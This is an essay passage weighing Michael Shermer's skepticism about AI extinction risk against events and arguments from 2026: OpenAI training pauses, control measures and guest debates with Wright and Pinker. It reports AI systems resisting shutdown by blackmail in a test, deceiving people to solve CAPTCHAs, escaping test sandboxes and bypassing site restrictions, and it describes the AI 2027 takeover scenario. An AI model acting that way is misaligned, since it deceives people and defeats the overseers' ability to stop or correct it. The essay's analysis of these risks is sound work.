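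OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It also decided to start again with better alignment rather than resume training the model involved. People noticed warning signs and stopped the model before it did anything catastrophic, much as Shermer predicted.

However, people did not always notice in time. An OpenAI agent had bypassed restrictions on an Australian government health statistics site in June, and the authorities learned of it only in September. California's attorney general sued the company in November over at least 80 escapes from test environments. The model of 20 September was also easy to stop. It was trying to answer a research question, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that it resisted being stopped. Two and a half hours was soon enough for that model, but the mind in Yudkowsky's calculation would do about 285 years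 of thinking in that time.

OpenAI has since improved its controls, which it describes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). It can now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, EconoTimes reported, and output stops automatically if the control system goes down. Teams of OpenAI's models try to break out of the sandboxes to find weaknesses. OpenAI does not claim that the sandboxes are impossible to breach.

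The pauses also weaken Swoboda and colleagues' doubts about whether a laboratory would ever stop. OpenAI stopped twice in three months, but alone, briefly and after an accident. When OpenAI announced the first pause in August, Anthropic said it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. By late September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for slower development and OpenAI's Sam Altman had backed him. TechSpot reported that this had already helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit, so companies that agree to slow down together may face legal trouble.

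### The record of failed prophecies

Shermer is correct that apocalyptic predictions have a "zero percent" success rate, but for human extinction no other rate could be observed, because nobody would be alive to record a prediction that came true. Every generation that looks back will find a success rate of zero, whether the risks it survived were tiny or large.

Shermer's 2017 *Skeptic* article has a looser meaning of "existential", a threat to a country or civilization. This meaning avoids the difficulty because such disasters leave survivors. But the rate is then no longer zero, because Philip of Macedon defeated the Athenians in 338 BC after Demosthenes had warned them that Philip threatened their independence.

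The record of failed predictions is still useful, because prophets of doom have often predicted famines, wars and collapses that would have left plenty of witnesses, and most of these did not happen when predicted. That is a good reason to distrust confident dates and to ask what evidence a prophet has. Humanity's long survival also suggests that the dangers it has faced for thousands of years are not very likely to wipe it out in any one century. That survival is much weaker evidence about superintelligence, which nobody has faced yet. Some reassuring predictions about AI have also failed, including Shermer's own estimate in 2012 that human-level AI was centuries away.

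### Better safe than sorry?

Shermer ends his 2024 essay by rejecting the precautionary principle, the rule that when great harm is possible, the burden of proof falls on those who say there is no danger. He objects that nobody can prove a negative, that the principle causes needless alarm and anxiety, and that pausing AI research would delay life-saving drugs and other benefits.

Shermer is right that nobody can prove a technology will never do harm, and a rule that required such proof would forbid almost everything. But safety rules rarely require it. A company must show in trials that a new drug is safe enough before selling it, and one could ask the same of an AI company. In his point about anxiety, Shermer assumes the answer to the main question, since alarm is needless only if the danger is not real.

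The harm caused by delay is a more serious matter. Simon, the commenter on Shermer's 2017 column, gave the usual reply, that an improbable event is worth spending money to prevent if it would be bad enough. For a rough calculation, suppose a six-month pause delayed AI-designed treatments that would have prevented a tenth of the deaths in that time. About 60 million people die each year, so the delay would lead to 3 million deaths. With 8 billion people alive, the pause would still save more lives than were lost, on average, if it cut the risk of extinction by more than about 0.04 percentage points. Counting future generations would lower that threshold further.

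The same arithmetic can justify almost any sacrifice to prevent almost any imaginable catastrophe, so anyone who uses it needs an independent reason to think the risk is real. They also need a reason to think a pause would reduce the risk and not just postpone it. Another commenter, Bill Pennock, told Simon that the risk was already very low and fail-safes were cheap, so AI was worth monitoring but public warnings of catastrophe were "unhelpful".

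Caution has been fairly expensive, though not ruinous. The Next Web reported that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers. In August the company also paused its largest training run. A pause doesn't have to stop medical research. The 2023 open letter asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Scientists could still have used existing AI to look for new drugs.

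## What happened when he discussed AI risk with his guests?

Shermer has invited guests from both sides of the argument onto his show. Russell, Bostrom and the author Robert Wright think advanced AI could bring catastrophe, while Pinker calls most extinction scenarios "preposterous". *Skeptic* has published notes on these episodes but lists most of the transcripts as "coming soon". The notes give the subjects of each conversation but not the answers, so readers can't tell from them whether anyone changed their mind.

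### From Russell to Goertzel

On 14 February 2020, Shermer recorded a conversation with Russell about Russell's book *Human Compatible*. According to Skeptic's *Michael Shermer with Stuart Russell*, Russell proposes that engineers build machines that are uncertain about what people want and are committed to people's goals, not their own.

A made-up example shows why uncertainty might help. A household robot estimates that its plan has a 90 percent chance of doing its owner 10 points of good and a 10 percent chance of doing her 50 points of harm. If it prevents her from stopping the plan, the expected benefit is 4 points. If it lets her stop the plan when it is harmful, the expected benefit is 9 points. Unlike the paperclip maximizer, the robot does better by leaving the off switch alone. But a robot that was certain of her wishes would gain nothing by leaving her the choice, and the method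 fails if she cannot tell a bad plan from a good one.

Shermer and Russell also discussed Russell's response to two skeptics, Pinker and Kevin Kelly. Shermer continued to rely on both skeptics in his 2024 essay.

The physicist and science fiction writer David Brin came on the show in April 2023, soon after the open letter calling for a pause and Yudkowsky's *Time* article. According to Skeptic's *AI SciFi*, they discussed both. Brin had written his own response to the letter. His general theory of how to control powerful rivals is that markets, democracy, courts, science and sports all turn competition to good use, provided that everyone can see what is going on and agreed rules deter cheating. Rival AIs might expose one another's faults in the same way. But this kind of competition needs a referee whom the competitors cannot fool or overpower, and it is hard to see who could referee superintelligences.

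Bostrom's 2024 episode was mostly about what would follow if AI went well. The topics in Skeptic's *An AI... Utopia?* include an economy without scarcity, mind uploading and how to tell whether an AI is sentient. They don't include alignment or the paperclip maximizer, so there is no sign that Shermer challenged Bostrom on the argument he had been criticizing since 2017. The episode does support Torres's complaint about Shermer's labels, since Bostrom, one of Shermer's leading "dystopians", was there to discuss utopia.

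*The Road to Singularity*, an episode of The Michael Shermer Show, came out on 1 September 2024, five weeks after the protopia essay. The guest, Ben Goertzel, leads several organizations working toward artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do roughly the range of tasks people can. According to Skeptic, he and Shermer discussed alignment, machine consciousness, universal basic income, dystopia, utopia and protopia.

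According to Skeptic, Shermer has also discussed existential risk from AI with Kelly, and machine consciousness with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) accepts that AI is already doing harm but dismisses extinction by 2030 as fantasy.

### Robert Wright and the evolution of machines

Wright appeared in episode 627, on 4 August 2026. He wrote *The Moral Animal*, a popular book on evolutionary psychology, so he knows the science behind Shermer's main argument. As a young journalist in 1983, he interviewed Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and he admits he missed the importance of what Hinton told him. He told Fortune (2026) that he now expects an "earthquake" in economics, politics and family life.

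In his new book, *The God Test*, Robert Wright argues that people's decisions about AI could lead to lasting dystopia or to a much better world. In *Robert Wright's New Book, The God Test, Launches Today*, the podcast host Liron Shapira reports that Wright thinks dystopia is likely within eight years on the present course and wants to slow AI down. A dystopia doesn't have to involve extinction, but a permanent one would fit Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe.

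On the show, Wright argued that deep learning, the method behind current AI, resembles evolution. A neural network is a huge set of adjustable numbers, which start out more or less random. During training, a program runs the network on an example, measures its error and nudges each number in the direction that would have reduced the error. After enough nudges, the network can translate French or write software, although no engineer wrote rules for either. Natural selection also shapes organisms according to results, by keeping traits that help them leave offspring.

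Wright adds that the two processes sometimes arrive at the same functions. He and Shermer discussed one possible example, theory of mind, which is the ability to work out what somebody else believes. Suppose a network is learning to predict the next word of a story in which Anna leaves her keys on the table and Ben moves them to a drawer while she is out. When Anna comes back for her keys, the network will predict better if it keeps track of where she thinks they are. Training favors any change that reduces the prediction error, so nobody has to design that ability into the network.

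Wright's argument is a problem for Shermer, who had called the comparison with human minds a "false analogy" in Scientific American and expected machines to lack our evolved drives. If Wright is correct, a machine could have a drive that no engineer built in. To defend his view, Shermer would have to show that training does not favor such drives.

He could fairly argue that evolution and training reward different things. Evolution favors whatever gets copied, so animals that take no care to stay alive leave fewer young. Training favors whatever reduces errors or earns rewards, and a network does not usually get a better score for wanting to survive. Selection can also produce friendliness, as thousands of years of breeding have done in most dogs. Wright's comparison therefore implies only that a machine's drives will depend on what its training rewards, not that it will want power.

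But training can reward behavior its designers didn't intend. An AI that earns rewards for finishing long tasks may learn to overcome any obstacle, including people. Language models also learn from human writing, which is full of fear, ambition and revenge. They have to model those motives to predict the writing, and they might pick up some of our drives as a result.

Publishers Weekly called Wright's *The God Test* "intriguing but unconvincing". Its review mentions two of his examples. Anthropic's Claude attempted blackmail to avoid being shut down, and OpenAI's GPT-4 convinced people online that it was not a robot so that they would solve CAPTCHA tests for it. The blackmail took place in a test with a fictional company, but it still shows that a model can act to stay switched on without an evolved fear of death. It does not show whether the model was imitating human stories, following a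 habit that training had rewarded, or working out that it could not finish its task if it was off.

Shermer pressed Wright on why a superintelligence would ever seek power, and on whether human extinction is a realistic possibility or "science-fiction doomerism", according to Skeptic. He also asked whether an AI understands what it says. They discussed the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a man who knows no Chinese follows a rulebook so well that people outside take him for a Chinese speaker. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. Wright argues that today's models do understand, according to the host of his Lawfare interview. A correct bioweapon recipe would work whether or not the system that produced it understood it.

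### The quarrel behind the Pinker episode

Shermer released his conversation with Pinker, episode 644, on 27 November 2026. Pinker had spent the autumn arguing with Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who helped write *AI 2027*, a forecast published in April 2025. In one of its endings, a superintelligence waits until its makers think they have solved alignment. It cures most diseases and ends poverty, then fills the prairies and ice caps with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030 it decides that people are in its way and kills nearly all of them with biological weapons.

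On 20 September, Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026) because, he said, such debates reward zingers and engage "the psychology of dominance". He set out his arguments in writing instead. Alexander answered them on 6 October in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), and Pinker published a much longer reply on 23 November, four days before the episode.

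The episode notes list three questions: whether greater intelligence brings a desire for power, what "superintelligence" means, and where estimates of the odds of extinction come from. Pinker and Alexander disagree about all three. According to the notes, Pinker wants more scrutiny of the arguments for doom. The notes do not include Shermer's own view.

### Does intelligence bring a desire for power?

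Pinker has argued since 2015 that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate. Alexander's argument doesn't depend on such a desire, because he thinks an AI can end up with goals its makers never intended. In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical review of the exchange, Robbins (2026) has the novelist Ayn Rand reply that a machine "wants nothing", much as Chorost argued. The superintelligence in *AI 2027* kills people because they are an obstacle to its expansion, not because it wants to dominate them.

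The two men disagree more sharply about how long machines will need people. Pinker replies that AI runs on chips that people make and electricity that people generate, and he sees this as a safeguard against an apocalypse. Alexander expects people to hand over control. The dependence Pinker describes, like Naam's point about chip factories, protects people only while it lasts, and in *AI 2027* the AI kills people after it has its own factories and solar panels. Companies have good commercial reasons to automate each part of the supply chain, though automating all of it would be an enormous undertaking.

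### What does "superintelligence" mean?

In his September letter, Pinker objected that people who fear AI treat intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals through dull and smart humans to an all-knowing machine. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Weather forecasting has such a limit, because small measurement errors grow until a forecast for a day several months ahead is worthless, however clever the forecaster. Pinker had earlier discussed a similar idea, that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns, in an email exchange published by the writer Richard Hanania.

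Alexander answered that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent still, and that at some point the models will surpass us. He thinks progress will level off eventually, but sees no reason it should do so just below human level. He also defended the idea of general intelligence. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists have found similar patterns in rats and primates. Among AIs, the models that translate best are also the best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events, often without special training in those skills.

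Alexander then went through Pinker's record. In 2022 Marcus had pointed out that GPT-2 and GPT-3 could not work out how many trophies are on a table if you put down two and then add one. Alexander predicted that bigger models would overcome such failures, and Pinker guessed that they would not. GPT-4 answered the trophy question easily. In 2023 Pinker noted that AIs could not tell that someone alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon, and wrote, "I doubt it will improve exponentially." Alexander wrote that by October 2026 an internal OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the mathematics of fluids.

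Alexander clearly wins on the predictions. Pinker's point about observation and experiment still holds, because even a brilliant AI would have to test a new drug or weapon before it could be sure that it worked. But an AI would not have to know everything to be dangerous. Humans drove many other species to extinction while knowing very little. However, ranking models by intelligence does not tell us how much intelligence it would take to defeat eight billion people who control the power stations. The case made in *AI 2027* depends on that amount, and we cannot work it out from correlations between test scores.

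### Where do the odds of extinction come from?

Alexander has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three, according to Pinker's *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). Pinker dismisses such figures as "moods with decimal points". In a 2023 statement reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he argued that people reach them by starting with a couple of assumptions and building a chain of abstract reasoning, adding "one dubious assumption after another". This is close to Shermer's complaint about a chain of ifs.

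Pinker is right that nobody has measured these probabilities. If a forecaster gives a hundred different events a 20 percent chance each, we can count whether about 20 of them happen, but we can't do that for extinction. But Pinker has no measurements either when he calls a scenario preposterous, which amounts to giving it a probability close to zero.

Pinker also makes *AI 2027* sound more rash than it was. He remarks that 2027, the year its authors had called most likely, was only about six weeks away, but in the passage he quotes, the AI kills people in mid-2030.

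Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey suggesting that such worries are common among AI researchers. It covered 1,580 people who had presented papers at major AI conferences. More than half gave at least a 10 percent chance to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and 72 percent wanted safety research to have higher priority. The respondents are experts on AI, not on extinction, so their figures are educated guesses. Shermer had written that most AI scientists are neither utopians nor dystopians. He may be right, since someone who sees a 10 percent chance of disaster still expects to avoid it, but the survey shows that such people can be seriously worried.

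Whether the risk is one in five or one in three makes little practical difference, since either would justify great efforts to reduce it. It matters far more whether the risk is one in five or almost zero. Even so, Pinker and Alexander are closer on policy than their tone suggests. Robbins points out that both consider AI dangerous and want governments to regulate it. Alexander would go further and limit computing power. The only futures he considers acceptable are one in which alignment research succeeds and one with a permanent ban on minds smarter than ours.
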